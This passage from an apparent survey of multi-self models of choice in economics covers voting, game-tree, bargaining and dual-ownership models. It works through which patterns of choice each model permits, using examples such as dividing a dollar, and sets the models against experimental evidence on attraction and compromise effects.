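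Another way to restrict the rule, which Green and Hojman consider, is to give the status quo extra points whenever it is available. A small bonus changes little, because slightly different weights can still tie every menu and the rest of the proof goes through. With a large enough bonus, the person chooses the status quo whenever it is available. If we know that x is the status quo, only the choice between y and z remains open, so only two of the 24 patterns are possible.

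### Two selves

Limiting the number of selves rules out more choice patterns than adopting the Borda rule does. Green and Hojman prove that with three options, two selves who vote under a monotonic rule cannot produce cyclic or third-place choice, which leaves at most 12 of the 24 patterns.

With only two selves, the heavier one wins every pair on which they disagree, so the choices from pairs follow its ranking and cannot form a cycle. Suppose this ranking is x-y-z. On the full menu, the heavier self puts x first and z last. Even if the lighter self ranks z first and x last, x has more weight than z in first place and in the top two places combined. The score of x is therefore at least as high as z's, so z cannot be the only winner.

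Under plurality, the heavier self also decides the choice from the full menu, so the lighter self has no effect and only six of the 12 patterns are possible. Any scoring rule that gives some points for the middle position permits all 12.

The divided dollar, of which the person can keep everything (x), 75 cents (y) or 50 cents (z), shows how the self with less weight can affect the outcome. Suppose the selfish self has weight 0.6, the fair-minded self has weight 0.4, and first, second and third place are worth 1, 0.7 and 0 points. The selfish self determines the choice from every pair. On the full menu, x gets 0.6 points from the selfish self and none from the fair-minded self. Both selves rank y second, so y gets 0.7, and z gets 0.4. The person therefore keeps the whole dollar when offered any pair that includes it, but keeps 75 cents when offered all three options, which is second-place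 choice.

If the selfish self's weight rose above 0.7, the person would also keep the whole dollar when choosing from the full menu. If the fair-minded self had the greater weight, the same two patterns would appear in mirror image, so these two selves can produce only four patterns under this rule. If the rule could change from menu to menu, they could produce all four types of choice, including a cycle. With a fixed rule, a cycle would refute the model, and so would taking 75 cents over 50 but dividing the dollar equally when all three options were available.

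### Is it a strength to cover everything?

Green and Hojman accept that choices alone can never refute their unrestricted model, but say this "may well be a strength rather than a weakness". Experimenters have reported all four types of choice among three options, and few systematic studies have used four or more. So Green and Hojman see no reason to expect that any family of choice functions will never be observed.

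This is a fair answer to someone who wants a general framework that can accommodate whatever people do, but it is less helpful to someone who wants evidence that people have several selves. Green and Hojman's evidence is also uneven. They cite Tversky (1969) and Roelofsma and Read (2000) for cycles and Simonson (1989) for second-place choice, but only the disputed survey of doctors for third-place choice.

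With three options, the Borda rule allows all the well-documented types of choice, and a clear case of third-place choice would refute it. The two-self model excludes both third-place choice and cycles, and the evidence for cycles is better. A voting model must have at least three selves to explain cycles.

### How many selves a rule needs

Green and Hojman's proof starts with a self for every possible ranking, which for ten options means millions of selves. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, ask how many are necessary. They too find that even a fully specified rule typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves. They also find that the number of IIA violations a rule is guaranteed to be able to explain grows in proportion to the number of selves.

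Ambrus and Rozen's working paper *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008) gives a figure for the proportion. Its selves have utility functions instead of rankings, so they can care about some differences more than others. Under an additional assumption of scale-invariance (roughly, that the units of utility do not matter), all but exceptional rules need at most five selves for each violation (in the paper's terms, five "reasons" for every "mistake"). Somebody with ten violations would need no more than about fifty selves.

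This limit, unlike the minimum number of rankings, depends on how often a person violates IIA, so a person with few violations never needs more than a few selves.

The reverse does not hold, because the figure is only an upper limit. Consider a voter who always chooses the median candidate and so constantly violates IIA. Explaining all of this voter's choices takes nearly as many rankings as there are candidates if a single self decides each menu, but only two if the selves vote together under a suitable scoring rule. The two selves have equal weight, and one ranks the candidates from left to right, the other from right to left. With five candidates, let the positions be worth 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0 points. From left to right, the candidates' totals are 10, 13, 14, 13 and 10, so the median wins. This works for any odd number of candidates as long as each step down the ranking loses more points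 than the one before.

Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. This information is easy to get for a married couple or a committee of five, because we can count the members. Nobody can count the motives in one person's head, so a limit on their number has to come from a theory.

### Majority votes on pairs

If we observe only choices from pairs, all the rules above become a majority vote. Voting theorists have studied how many equal voters it takes to produce any pattern of results, where a pattern is a list of which option wins in each pair. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, by Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, reviews this research.

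McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any pattern of majority preferences between pairs of options, there is a group of voters who produce it. His method uses two voters for each pair. To make x beat y among four options, one voter ranks them x-y-z-w and the other ranks them w-z-x-y. Both rank x above y, and their votes on every other pair cancel. Ten options have 45 pairs, so this method takes 90 voters. In 1959 Stearns showed that the number of voters never has to exceed the number of options by more than two, so 12 voters are enough for ten options.

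Erdős and Moser, in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, found a way for each couple of voters to settle more pairs of options than in McGarvey's method. Both members of a couple rank every option in one group above every option in another, but they order the options within each group in opposite ways. Their votes therefore settle every pair between the two groups and cancel out on every pair within a group. With three options in each group, one couple settles nine pairs, while McGarvey would need nine couples. Erdős and Moser prove that, by combining such couples, a constant times n/log n voters is enough for n options.

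A simple argument credited to Stearns shows that the number of voters needed cannot be much smaller. A hundred options have 4,950 pairs and therefore about 10¹⁴⁹⁰ possible patterns. One voter can rank a hundred options in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, so nine voters can vote in at most about 10¹⁴²² ways, which is too few to produce all the patterns.

For a person with only a few selves, the exact limits matter more than these general formulas. Bachmeier and colleagues report that three equal voters can produce every pattern of pairwise choices on up to seven options. So if an experimenter offers seven options in pairs, no result could refute the theory that three equal selves vote on each pair. With eight options, there are some patterns that three equal voters cannot produce.

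In 1989 Gilboa described such a pattern with more than 50 options. *A smallest tournament graph that cannot be the result of 2/3-majority voting* presents one with eight, which no electorate can produce if the winner of each pair must have at least two thirds of the votes. Three voters therefore cannot produce it by majority vote, because any majority of three is at least two thirds.

Very little is known about which patterns five voters cannot produce. A counting argument like the one above shows that such a pattern exists on 42 options, but the smallest example that Bachmeier and colleagues could describe has 603,979,799 options. A theory of five equal selves is therefore refutable in principle, but an experimenter who offered only pairs would hardly know which choices to look for. A better test would also include larger menus, where the rule makes further predictions.

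### Voting for every acceptable option

Alcantud and colleagues describe a voting model that remains testable with any number of selves. Each self endorses the options on a menu to which it prefers nothing else there, and it may endorse several or none. The person finds an option acceptable if more than a fixed share of the selves endorse it. A self's preferences need not form a ranking, and a self may reject an option outright, as someone with an allergy rejects chocolate cake.

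Suppose a mother choosing a film for two children accepts any film that is at least one child's favourite. Alice ranks y above z above x, and Tom ranks x above y above z. From all three films, the mother accepts x and y. If only x and z are available, she accepts both, because z is now Alice's favourite. No single ranking explains this, even with ties. Under such a ranking, her first choice would mean that x is better than z, and her second would mean that they are equally good.

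But the model does exclude some choices. If a self prefers nothing on a menu to a given option, that remains true when other options are removed. The option therefore loses no endorsements, and if it is acceptable on a large menu, it remains acceptable on every smaller menu that contains it. Someone who would accept z from {x, y, z} but not from {x, z} refutes the model, however many selves we allow. Alcantud and colleagues prove that the model has no other testable implication. The implication is the same whether an option needs one endorsement or a majority, so we cannot tell from choices alone which share the person uses.

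The model is testable because each option has to reach a threshold instead of beating the others. In the plurality example above, z won because its opponents split the vote, and it lost when it faced only one. Under a threshold, how the votes for other options split doesn't matter. But sometimes no option reaches the threshold, and the model then predicts that the person chooses nothing. If the person always accepts exactly one option, the condition reduces to IIA, and the model explains only the six patterns that come from one ranking.

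### Judging what is good for the person

Green and Hojman also use the selves to judge whether a change makes the person better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe Green and Hojman's criterion as unanimity among the conflicting preferences and object that it generally differs from standard welfare economics even when a person's choices fit a single ranking.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains the difference with two options. Suppose somebody always chooses x over y. A standard economist concludes that x is better for this person. In the voting model, the choice shows only that selves with more than half the weight prefer x. A minority may prefer y, and it may matter more to the person's well-being than its voting weight suggests, or care much more about the outcome. So Green and Hojman can conclude only that the selves may all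 prefer x but cannot all prefer y.

On Bernheim's account, Green and Hojman see this caution as a merit. They think the standard conclusion goes further than the choices justify, because it leaves out minority preferences that never prevail. Both sides agree that the choices don't show whether such a minority exists, but they disagree about what an economist should do in that case.

Choices that violate IIA can leave the same question open too. In the divided-dollar example, a selfish self with weight 0.6 and a fair-minded self with weight 0.4 disagree about every pair of options. Replacing the fair-minded self with one that ranks 75 cents first, 50 cents second and the whole dollar last leaves the person's choices under the same rule unchanged. But both selves now prefer keeping 75 cents to keeping 50, so 75 cents is better by unanimity, whereas unanimity doesn't rank the two options for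 the original selves.

Bernheim thinks this problem remains even if a model is testable and passes its tests, because a rival model with different selves may pass them too. He also questions the decision to consider only scoring rules. Green and Hojman say that the person chooses *as if* the selves voted, and he sees no reason to give this description more weight than another that fits the choices equally well.

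Bernheim and Rangel would rank the options without referring to the selves. Roughly, they count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the divided-dollar example, the person never takes the equal split when a larger share is available, so both larger shares count as better. The criterion does not rank 75 cents against the whole dollar, because the person takes the whole dollar when those are the only two options but 75 cents from the full menu. This criterion needs no assumption about how the person decides, but if the fair-minded self does exist, the criterion ranks that self's favourite option last.

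## Selves who play a game against each other

In a voting model, each self votes according to its own ranking without considering what the other selves will do. Other models treat the selves as players who move one after another in a game and foresee each other's later moves. *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2013) proved that such games can produce any choice function if we are free to design the game. *Rationalizability of choice functions by game trees* (Xu and Zhou, 2007) had already shown that the theory becomes testable if each option appears only once in the game.

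Bossert and Sprumont write about groups of people. In *Choice by sequential procedures*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2013) interpret Xu and Zhou's players as the conflicting selves of one person. The mathematics is the same whether the players are separate people or selves.

### Backward induction on a small tree

We can turn the divided dollar into a game between the selfish self and the fair-minded self. The selfish self moves first. It can take 75 cents, which ends the game, or it can let the fair-minded self choose between the whole dollar and 50 cents.

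We find the outcome by *backward induction*, starting with the last move. The fair-minded self would choose 50 cents over the whole dollar. The selfish self foresees this, so its choice is between 75 cents and 50 cents, and it takes 75.

When an option is missing from the menu, we remove every branch that leads only to that option. A player with one branch left has no decision to make. If keeping 50 cents is not an option, the fair-minded self could only keep the whole dollar, so the selfish self lets it move and the person keeps the dollar. If keeping the whole dollar is not an option, the selfish self compares 75 cents with 50 and takes 75. If keeping 75 cents is not an option, the selfish self has to let the fair-minded self move, and the person keeps 50 cents.

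So the person takes the dollar over 75 cents, 75 cents over 50, and 50 cents over the dollar. Two selves who vote under a fixed monotonic rule can never produce such cyclic choices. The cycle appears here because the fair-minded self decides between the dollar and 50 cents while the selfish self decides the other two pairs, even though neither self has a cyclic ranking.

### A tree for third-place choice

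Bossert and Sprumont also allow an option to appear at the end of several branches. Suppose a person's choices from pairs rank the whole dollar first, 50 cents second and 75 cents third, but the person keeps 75 cents when all three are available. Neither a single ranking nor the Borda rule can explain this third-place choice.

Bossert and Sprumont explain it with a tree of five decision points, each with its own player, but our two selves can make all five decisions. The selfish self first picks branch A or branch B. In branch A, the fair-minded self chooses between the dollar and 50 cents. In branch B, the fair-minded self can either choose between the dollar and 75 cents or let the selfish self choose between the dollar and 50 cents.

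| Menu | Outcome of branch A | Outcome of branch B | Selfish self's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar, 75 cents, 50 cents | 50 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| Dollar, 75 cents | Dollar | 75 cents | Dollar |
| Dollar, 50 cents | 50 cents | Dollar | Dollar |
| 75 cents, 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |

When all three options are available, the fair-minded self can avoid the dollar in both branches, so the selfish self cannot take it. The selfish self takes the dollar if either 50 cents or 75 cents is missing, because branch A then leads only to the dollar in the first case and branch B does in the second.

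### The construction for any number of options

The same idea works for more options. Suppose a person follows one ranking on every menu except the full one, where they take some option b instead of their favourite, a. For each option other than a, the tree has a player who chooses between that option and a, and prefers that option. If any of these options is missing from the menu, the player who would have taken it has to take a instead. The players who move earlier rank a first, so they choose moves that lead to it. On the full menu, they cannot reach a, so they settle for b, which they rank second. A further branch handles menus that lack a.

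If the person departs from the ranking on a smaller menu instead, three more players are enough to confine the exception to that menu.

Now suppose there are exceptions on two menus, C and D. We build one game that gives the person's real choice on every menu except C, where it gives the highest-ranked option. We build another that does the same with D as the exception. A new first player then picks which game to play. The pick matters only on C and D, where one game leads to the real choice and the other to the highest-ranked option. We give the new player a ranking that prefers the real choice in both cases. These two requirements could conflict only if the real choice from each menu were the highest-ranked option in the other. Each of the two options would then have to be below the other in the original ranking, which is impossible. Repeating this step handles any number of exceptions.

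For N options, the tree for a single exception on the full menu has 2N − 1 decision points. The tree for an exception on a smaller menu with n options has 2n + 2. Each further exception roughly doubles the tree, because the new player connects two games that each handle one fewer exception. Sen's tea-party guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With four slices, any single ranking fails to match the guest's choices on at least four menus. The construction needs up to 71 decision points to produce these choices, whereas Kalai and colleagues need only two rankings.

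These figures are for one method of building a tree, and much smaller trees sometimes work. For second-place choice among three options, Bossert and Sprumont use only three players. The first player ranks the options x-y-z and decides which of the other two will choose from the menu. Those two rank the options z-x-y and y-x-z. When all three options are available, they would take z and y, so the first player picks the one who would take y. From any pair that contains x, one of them would take x, so the first player picks that one.

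One self can move several times, so there can also be far fewer selves than decision points. Four options have only 24 possible rankings, so the guest never needs more than 24 selves. It is still hard to believe that somebody reaching for a slice of cake works through dozens of moves by selves who all predict each other correctly, but we could not refute this account from the guest's choices alone.

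### When each option appears only once

Xu and Zhou allow any rankings and any shape of tree, but they require each option to appear at the end of exactly one branch. The small tree in which the selfish self moved first meets this condition, but the tree for third-place choice does not, because the dollar appears in it three times.

In a tree without repetition, the paths to any two options separate at a single point, and the player at that point decides between those two options whatever else is on the menu. Suppose the person chooses x over each other option when only the two are available. Then at every point on the path to x, the player prefers x to anything the other branches could lead to, so the person must choose x from the full menu.

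So second-place and third-place choice both refute Xu and Zhou's model, but cyclic choice does not. We can produce all six cyclic patterns by changing the rankings and which option stands alone on the first player's branch. The model therefore permits 12 of the 24 patterns for three options. Two selves who vote under a fixed monotonic rule can also produce only 12, but these include second-place choice rather than cycles. The compromise effect counts against Xu and Zhou's model when it takes the form of second-place choice.

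Xu and Zhou found two conditions that a choice function meets exactly when their model can explain it. Giarlotta and colleagues state both. *Weak separability* requires that we can split any menu of at least two options into two groups, so that the person chooses as if by picking a winner from each group and then choosing between the winners. The same split must still work when some options are missing from either group. The two groups correspond to the two branches at the first decision point.

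Second-place choice violates this condition. Suppose a person takes x over y, y over z, x over z, and y from all three. If we group y with z, y wins the group and then loses to x. If we group x with y or with z, x wins its group and then beats the remaining option. The condition fails because every split leads to x, while the person takes y from all three.

The other condition, *divergence consistency*, matters only with four or more options. Suppose a person chooses x₁ from {x₁, y₁, y₂} and y₁ from {x₁, x₂, y₁}, and their pairwise choices within each menu form a cycle. Then they must choose x₁ over y₁ exactly when they choose y₂ over x₂.

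This condition ensures that the first player has a consistent ranking. Suppose one restaurant serves chicken and duck, and another serves cod and eel. The first player picks the restaurant, and the second orders the food, preferring chicken to duck and cod to eel. When each restaurant has only one dish left, the person takes chicken over cod, cod over duck, duck over eel, and eel over chicken. These choices form a cycle, so the first player has no consistent ranking. With larger menus, the person chooses in the same way between the dishes the second player would order at each restaurant.

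These choices satisfy weak separability, because we can always group the dishes by restaurant. But the self that picks the restaurant would need a circular ranking. No other tree avoids this, because when three options form a cycle, the one the person takes from all three must branch off alone. The person takes eel from chicken, duck and eel, which puts chicken and duck together. They take chicken from chicken, cod and eel, which puts cod and eel together. So the tree has to separate the dishes by restaurant, and the choices refute the model. Apesteguia and Ballester study a looser version that allows a self to have circular preferences, and they cite a proof by Horan that it explains more choice functions than the original.

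### How much the restricted model rules out

There are 864 patterns of choice among four options, if patterns that differ only in the options' names count as one. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements*, check the possible trees case by case and find that Xu and Zhou's model explains 11 of the 864 patterns, or about 1.3%. One of the 11 comes from a single ranking. In the other ten, the choices from pairs contain a cycle.

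The share soon becomes tiny as the number of options grows. With 16 options, we can pick 20 groups of four so that no two groups share more than one option. If someone chooses at random, their choices within one group are independent of their choices within the others, and each group has an 11 in 864 chance of fitting the model. The chance that all 20 fit is therefore less than one in 10³⁷. A good fit to a complete record of this size would be strong evidence that the person chooses systematically.

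But it would not be strong evidence that the person has several selves. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their looser version of the model explains exactly the same choices as a procedure without players. In this procedure, the person sorts the options into classes and subclasses of similar options, compares options within the smallest classes first, and discards the loser of each comparison. Someone who picks the best poultry dish and the best fish dish, and then compares the two, could have a single self with an unusual way of making comparisons. They also show that applying a fixed list of criteria in order can explain everything that these game trees can.

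### Why repetition removes the test

Bossert and Sprumont's theorem depends on letting options appear more than once in the tree. If each option appeared only once, the same player would always decide between the same two options. Repetition allows the rest of the menu to determine who decides. In the tree for third-place choice, the selfish self makes the final choice between the dollar and 75 cents when only those two are available. When 50 cents is available too, the fair-minded self can eliminate the dollar before the selfish self compares the branches. This restores the freedom of Kalai and colleagues' model, where any self may decide any menu.

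Limiting the number of selves does not restore the test for three options. If options may repeat, two selves with suitable rankings can produce all 24 choice patterns by moving several times.

Knowing the game tree can make the theory testable. Suppose we know that a person's first self either takes y or leaves a later self to choose between x and z, but we don't know either self's ranking. The three choices from pairs then determine the choice from the full menu, so only eight of the 24 patterns are possible. Bossert and Sprumont contrast their approach with that of Ray and Zhou (2001), who fix the tree and who moves at each point, and find conditions that the observed choices must satisfy. For selves inside one person, a psychological theory has to supply the number of selves and the order of moves. Bossert and Sprumont's theorem shows that without such a theory, any choices from menus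 are consistent with the assumption that the selves reason by backward induction.

### Ties and random choice

Bossert and Sprumont assume that the players are never indifferent and that the person always makes the same choice from a given menu. Later work dropped each assumption and again found that games can explain any pattern of choices.

*Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck 2014) extends the theorem to records that may list several acceptable options for a menu, allowing ties in the players' rankings. The result covers even someone who would accept z from {x, y, z} but not from {x, z}. That pattern refutes the endorsement model of Alcantud and colleagues.

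Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, study records that give the probability of each choice from each menu. They prove that for every such record, there is a game that produces it when the players' preferences vary at random. This holds even for records in which adding a third option to a menu of two makes one of the original two more likely to be chosen.

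## Exactly two selves: compromise or taking turns

Bossert and Sprumont's games can explain any pattern of choices because nothing limits the number of moves. Models with exactly two selves and one definite rule can explain far fewer. In some of these models the selves look for a compromise, and in others they take turns, with one self choosing alone from each menu.

### Two selves who bargain

In the model of de Clippel and Eliaz, each self scores every option on the menu by counting how many of the other available options it ranks lower. Each option then has two scores, and the person chooses the option whose lower score is highest. If two options tie, both are acceptable. Three can never tie, because two of them would then have the same score from the same self, and a self with a strict ranking gives every option a different score.

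Here are the scores when the selfish self and the fair-minded self divide a dollar.

| Amount the person keeps | Selfish self's score | Fair-minded self's score | Lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dollar | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 cents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 cents | 0 | 2 | 0 |

From the full menu, the person keeps 75 cents, which neither self ranks first. In any pair, each option gets a score of 1 from one self and 0 from the other, so both are acceptable. The person therefore shows the compromise effect, accepting either 75 cents or 50 cents when those are the only options but choosing 75 cents when keeping the whole dollar is also possible.

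The same rule produces the *attraction effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it joins the menu. Suppose a tenant is choosing between flat A, close to work, and flat B, close to good schools. One self cares about the commute and the other about the schools, so both flats are acceptable. Then flat C comes on the market. It is a little further than B from both work and the schools, but still closer to the schools than A. The commuting self ranks the flats A-B-C, and the school self ranks them B-C-A. A scores 2 + 0 = 2, B scores 1 + 2 = 3, and C scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the tenant takes B. Adding C gives B an extra point from each self, but gives A an extra point only from the commuting self.

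If the person added the two scores, as under the Borda rule, B would still win with 3 points. But the three ways of dividing the dollar would each have 2 points, so there would be no compromise effect.

Economists also call this rule *fallback bargaining*, because we can describe it as a gradual retreat. Each self at first accepts only its favourite. If the favourites differ, each also accepts its second choice, then its third, until both accept the same option.

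De Clippel and Eliaz cite a result by Anbarci in which backward induction leads to the same outcome. The selves take turns proposing an option. If the other self refuses it, the option drops out and the self that refused makes the next proposal. Suppose the selfish self proposes 75 cents. If the fair-minded self refuses, it must propose either the dollar, which the selfish self would accept, or 50 cents, which the selfish self would refuse, leaving only the dollar. The fair-minded self foresees this and accepts 75 cents. Proposing the dollar first would not help the selfish self, because the fair-minded self would refuse it and the outcome would still be 75 cents.

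### What the bargaining model forbids

A choice between two options shows whether the selves agree. Option x *beats* y if x is the only acceptable option in {x, y}, which happens when both selves prefer x. If the selves disagree, both options are acceptable and x and y *tie*.

If a person has only one acceptable option on every menu, the selves must agree about every pair, so they share a single ranking. The model then allows only six of the 24 possible choice patterns for three options, and cyclic, second-place or third-place choice would refute it.

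The model explains more if the record can list several acceptable options. With three options, each pair then has three possible entries and the full menu has seven, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible records. The model can explain 21 of them, or one in nine.

| Example of the selves' rankings | Choices from pairs | Acceptable from {x, y, z} | Number of records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x-y-z and x-y-z | x beats y and z, y beats z | x | 6 |
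| x-y-z and x-z-y | x beats y and z, y and z tie | x | 3 |
| x-y-z and y-x-z | x and y tie, both beat z | x and y | 3 |
| x-y-z and y-z-x | y beats z, x ties with both | y (attraction effect) | 6 |
| x-y-z and z-y-x | All pairs tie | y (compromise effect) | 3 |

De Clippel and Eliaz prove that, for any number of options, some pair of rankings explains a complete record exactly when the record meets eight conditions. In the table below, an option is a *compromise* between two others if every pair of the three ties, but it is the only acceptable option when all three are available.

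| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Pairwise consistency | If x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. |
| Efficiency | No option on the menu beats an acceptable one. |
| Attraction | If an acceptable option beats a newcomer to the menu, the acceptable options are now exactly the earlier ones that beat the newcomer. |
| Existence of a compromise | If all the pairs among three options tie, only one of the three is acceptable when all are available. |
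| No better compromise | If two options are both acceptable, the menu contains no compromise between them. |
| Removing an alternative | If we remove an option that is not the only acceptable one, at least one acceptable option stays acceptable. |
| Symmetry | Suppose x and y are both acceptable. If removing some third option would make x unacceptable, removing some third option would also make y unacceptable. |
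| Overcoming a compromise | If y is a compromise between x and z, and w is the only acceptable option when all four are available, then w beats y. |

The model rules out someone who would take any tea on offer, whether the shop has two of three teas or all three, because one of the three would have to be a compromise. This is odd, since the person may not care which tea they drink. They are ruled out because the model gives each self a strict ranking.

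With four options, a record of choices can be inconsistent with the model even if the choices within every set of three are consistent with it. Suppose all pairs tie. The selves' rankings must then be exact opposites, so the options lie on a line from one self's favourite to the other's. Suppose also that the person takes b from {a, b, c} and d from every other menu of three or more. Then b must lie between a and c, and d must lie both between a and b and between b and c, which is impossible because d would be on both sides of b.

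The model is harder to test when only one choice is recorded from each menu, as in many experiments. When two options tie, the person may take either, and the experimenter cannot see that the other was also acceptable. All 24 patterns of choice from three options then fit the model. If the two selves have opposite rankings, with the full menu's choice in the middle, each pair ties and any choices from the pairs will fit.

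With four options, six single choices can still refute the model. Suppose a person takes a over d, b over d and c over d, but takes d from {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. At least one self must rank a above d, and the same is true for b and c. Since there are only two selves, one of them must rank two of these options above d, say a and b. That self ranks d last in {a, b, d}, so d's lower score there is 0. The other self can rank only one option last, so a or b scores at least 1 from both selves, and the person would not take d.

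Unlike most voting models, this one remains testable with any number of selves, because x beats y only if all of them prefer x. Someone who would take only x from {x, y}, but would accept y from a larger menu that includes x, refutes every version. The indifferent tea drinker refutes only the version with two selves, since three selves who rank the teas x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y would make all three acceptable.

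### Evidence on the attraction effect

In a typical experiment, as de Clippel and Eliaz describe it, a control group splits about equally between A and B, and most people in another group choose B when C is also available. They treat the equal split as a tie for one representative person. But the split could also arise if half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. In the model, adding C would not change these people's choices.

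Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed online participants photographs of olive-oil bottles. When participants chose between a full big bottle and a cheaper, full small one, 42.5% chose the big one. When the options also included a partly filled big bottle at the same price as the full big one, 69.9% chose the full big bottle. Adding a partly filled small bottle similarly increased the share who chose the full small one.

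The effect reversed when the options differed in qualities such as colour, and adding an inferior option made the similar, better option less popular. Brendl and colleagues suggest that someone choosing among a white shirt and two blue ones may group the blue shirts together, so the worse one spoils the impression of the better one.

This reversal is a problem for the bargaining model. If both of a person's selves think C is worse than B, adding C cannot make B unacceptable, so B's share of the choices should not fall unless people also change how they break ties. The result comes from comparing groups, so it does not show which individuals violate the model's conditions.

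The size of the effect is also in doubt. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2020) found the effect in an experiment with risky choices, but it was smaller than earlier work suggested and varied considerably between people. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. Inferior wines shifted preferences towards the wine that outclassed them, but only by about 1%.

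With three options, the model predicts that a shopper who was torn between two wines will switch entirely to the favoured one. A shift of 1% therefore suggests that few shoppers choose this way, though shoppers may not have noticed the inferior wines. Devine and colleagues had to infer what was on the shelf from what other customers bought in the same shop that day.

De Clippel and Eliaz expect both effects to depend on how far apart the options are, which their scores don't measure. If one option rates 100 on the first quality and 1 on the second, and another rates 1 and 100, then a third option that rates 50 on both is an attractive compromise. A third option that rates 2 on both would get the same scores, though it is not an attractive compromise. Adding up the distances to the worse options instead of counting them would not be enough, because the lower of this option's two scores would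 still be higher than the lower score of either other option. De Clippel and Eliaz therefore suggest a variant that measures distances and also gives some weight to each option's higher score.

### Recovering the two rankings

Choices reveal much more about the selves under the bargaining model than under the voting model. If somebody takes only x from {x, y}, the voting model implies that selves with most of the weight prefer x, while the bargaining model implies that both selves do. When the selves disagree about every pair among three options, the choice from all three shows which one both selves rank second. If there are only three options in total, each of the 21 possible records of choices comes from a different pair of rankings, so we can recover both rankings, though not which self has which.

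With four options, we cannot always tell which preferences belong to the same self. Suppose both selves rank restaurants a and b above c and d, but disagree about the order within each pair. We cannot tell whether the self that prefers a to b also prefers c to d. The disagreement about c and d affects the choice only when a and b are both closed, and then c and d tie regardless of which self prefers c.

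We can split the options into the smallest possible blocks such that every option in a higher block beats every option in a lower one. Swapping the two selves' rankings within a block leaves the person's choices unchanged, and de Clippel and Eliaz prove that this is the only ambiguity about the rankings. If three blocks contain at least two options each, four different pairs of rankings fit the record, and each further block with at least two options doubles that number.

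### One self owns each decision

In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) assume that each menu has an owner, one of the two selves, which chooses its favourite option from that menu. If either self could own any menu, this would be Kalai and colleagues' model with two rankings, so Bhardwaj and LiCalzi study rules that determine the owner.

They start with a short lemma. Suppose menu A is part of a larger menu B, and the person takes an option from B that is also in A, but takes something else from A. Then A and B have different owners. If one self owned both, the option it took from B would be its favourite in B and therefore also in A, so it would have taken the same option from A. So every violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) reveals a change of owner.

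The lemma shows that some simple behaviour needs more than two owners. Suppose a consultant on expenses likes a five-star hotel best, then a four-star, a three-star, a two-star and finally a hostel. If the hostel has a bed, she feels unable to justify the five-star hotel. If the two-star hotel has a room, she feels unable to justify the five-star or the four-star.

| Available | Her choice |
| --- | --- |
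| Five-star, four-star, three-star | Five-star |
| The same three and the hostel | Four-star |
| The same three, the hostel and the two-star | Three-star |

Each menu contains the ones above it, and all three choices are available on all three menus. By the lemma, any two of these menus have different owners, so the consultant's choices require three owners. Yet she uses only two criteria, one to eliminate hotels and the other to choose among the rest. Two criteria that both apply to every menu can therefore produce choices that two selves taking turns could not make.

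### Ownership that changes at most once

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's *monotone* rule fits a parent who lets a child decide small matters. As options are added to a menu, ownership of the choice may pass from the child to the parent, but it never passes back. When this happens may depend on which options are on the menu as well as how many.

The rule has one testable implication, which is that IIA can fail at most once as we keep adding options to a menu. Suppose someone chooses x from {x, y}, y from {x, y, z} and x again from {w, x, y, z}. By the lemma, the owner changes at both steps, so with only two selves, the first owner must return at the second step. These three choices refute the rule, although two selves who switched freely could explain them.

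With three options, the rule allows all 24 choice functions. The child can choose from every pair and the parent from the full menu, and Bhardwaj and LiCalzi let the child have circular preferences, so even cyclic choices fit. With four options, the rule allows 2,808 of the 20,736 choice functions, or about 14%. Two selves with proper rankings who switch freely can explain about 85% of them.

Violations of IIA also identify the owners. If someone takes x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, the child must own {x, y} and the parent must own {x, y, z} and every larger menu that contains it. The person's other choices from pairs may not reveal an owner. If they take y over z, for example, either self could own {y, z}. If the choices never violate IIA, one self could own every menu.

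### One owner for all pairs

Under the *simple* rule, the same self chooses from every menu of two options, and either self may choose from any larger menu. Both selves must have proper rankings. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi intend the rule to describe a person who makes simple choices quickly and thinks harder about larger menus.

The choices from pairs must therefore form a ranking, which rules out the six cyclic patterns for three options. The other 18 patterns are possible because one self can choose from the pairs while the other, which can rank any option first, chooses from the full menu.

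The rule also restricts choices from larger menus. If the person chooses an option that loses to another option on the menu when only those two are offered, the self that decides pairs cannot have made that choice. The other self must have made it, so that self ranks the chosen option above everything else on the menu. All the comparisons inferred this way must fit into one ranking.

Four choices are enough to refute the rule. Suppose someone takes a over x and b over y, but takes x from {a, x, y} and y from {b, x, y}. The self that chooses from pairs prefers a to x, so the other self must have taken x from {a, x, y} and must rank x above y. Likewise, the other self must have taken y from {b, x, y} and must rank y above x, but it cannot hold both rankings. With four options, the simple rule allows 2,616 choice functions, or about 13% of the total.

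The choices from pairs give us the ranking of the self that makes them. We learn about the other self, including whether it exists, only when the person's choices from larger sets depart from this ranking. If someone's choices from pairs rank x above y above z, but the person takes y when all three are available, the other self ranks y first, and we cannot tell how it ranks x and z.

### The self whose favourite the other ranks higher

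Unlike the rules above, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's third rule, *Borda ownership*, makes ownership of a menu depend on the selves' opinions. It gives the menu to the self whose favourite the other self ranks higher. If the two rankings are equally high, the selves share ownership and both favourites are acceptable.

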